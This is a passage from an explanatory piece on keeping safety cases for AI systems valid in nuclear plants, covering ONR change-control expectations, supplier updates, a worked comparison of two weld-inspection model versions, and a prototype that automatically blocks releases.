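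ONR doesn't think every change needs complete revalidation, but it wants operators to decide how they will judge whether a change affects the inputs, the data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. The best time to make a table like the one above is before anything changes, when nobody is under pressure to restart production. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for AI in medical devices. A manufacturer can describe planned changes and the tests for them in its original application, and doesn't need a new application for changes that stay within the plan.

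### New uses and suppliers' updates

A second plant that wants to use the model cannot copy the first plant's safety case. According to ONR's 2026 findings, moving an AI system to a new application requires reassessing its assurance case and whether it suits the new claim, even if it performs a similar function. Lessons from the first plant can speed up this work, but they help less if the second plant relies on the model more heavily, as it would if the first had use A and the second wanted use B.

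Updates from an outside supplier are harder to control than the plant's own changes. ONR expects supply contracts to provide for secure and traceable updates, and warns that suppliers may withhold evidence on intellectual property grounds. The duty holder remains legally accountable, so it needs enough in-house expertise to judge what it is buying.

Suppose the weld company offers version 3.3. The plant can run it alongside version 3.2 for 10,000 welds, acting only on the old version's flags. If the two disagree on 100 welds, the plant only needs to test those 100 with ultrasound to learn which version missed more defects, because the versions were both right or both wrong on all the others. If 8 of the 100 are defective, and the new version flagged 6 of them and the old version the other 2, then the new version missed 4 fewer defects in total.

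If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 14% of the time, so this is only modest evidence of an improvement. The comparison also doesn't measure how many defects both versions missed.

### Safety cases that update themselves

Some developers release new models every week, and no committee could rewrite a safety case that often. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao proposes automating part of the work. Each test result is recorded in a standard format with the property tested, a description, the measure, the value, the evidence and the conditions. In one example, an image classifier keeps 85% accuracy under a specified attack, and the evidence includes the model's checksum.

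Software then combines the records as developers assemble the system. If a required record is missing or a value is below its limit, the software blocks the release. Zhao built a prototype and applied it to one case, a language model that looks up documents before answering. The prototype blocked releases that broke a preset safety policy.

This shows that software can enforce a written policy, but not that the policy's limits are strict enough or that its rules for combining results are sound. Zhao suggests that a cautious rule for two models that vote might take the lower of their scores, so that 80% and 60% give 60%. But if the system needs both models to be right, and they fail on different inputs, it could be right only 40% of the time.

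Automation is most reliable at detecting changes to files. If the weld company retrains its model, the checksum changes and the old test results no longer count. But if the plant replaces its X-ray detector, the model's checksum stays the same, and the software keeps accepting the old results unless somebody has listed the detector among the conditions and records the change.
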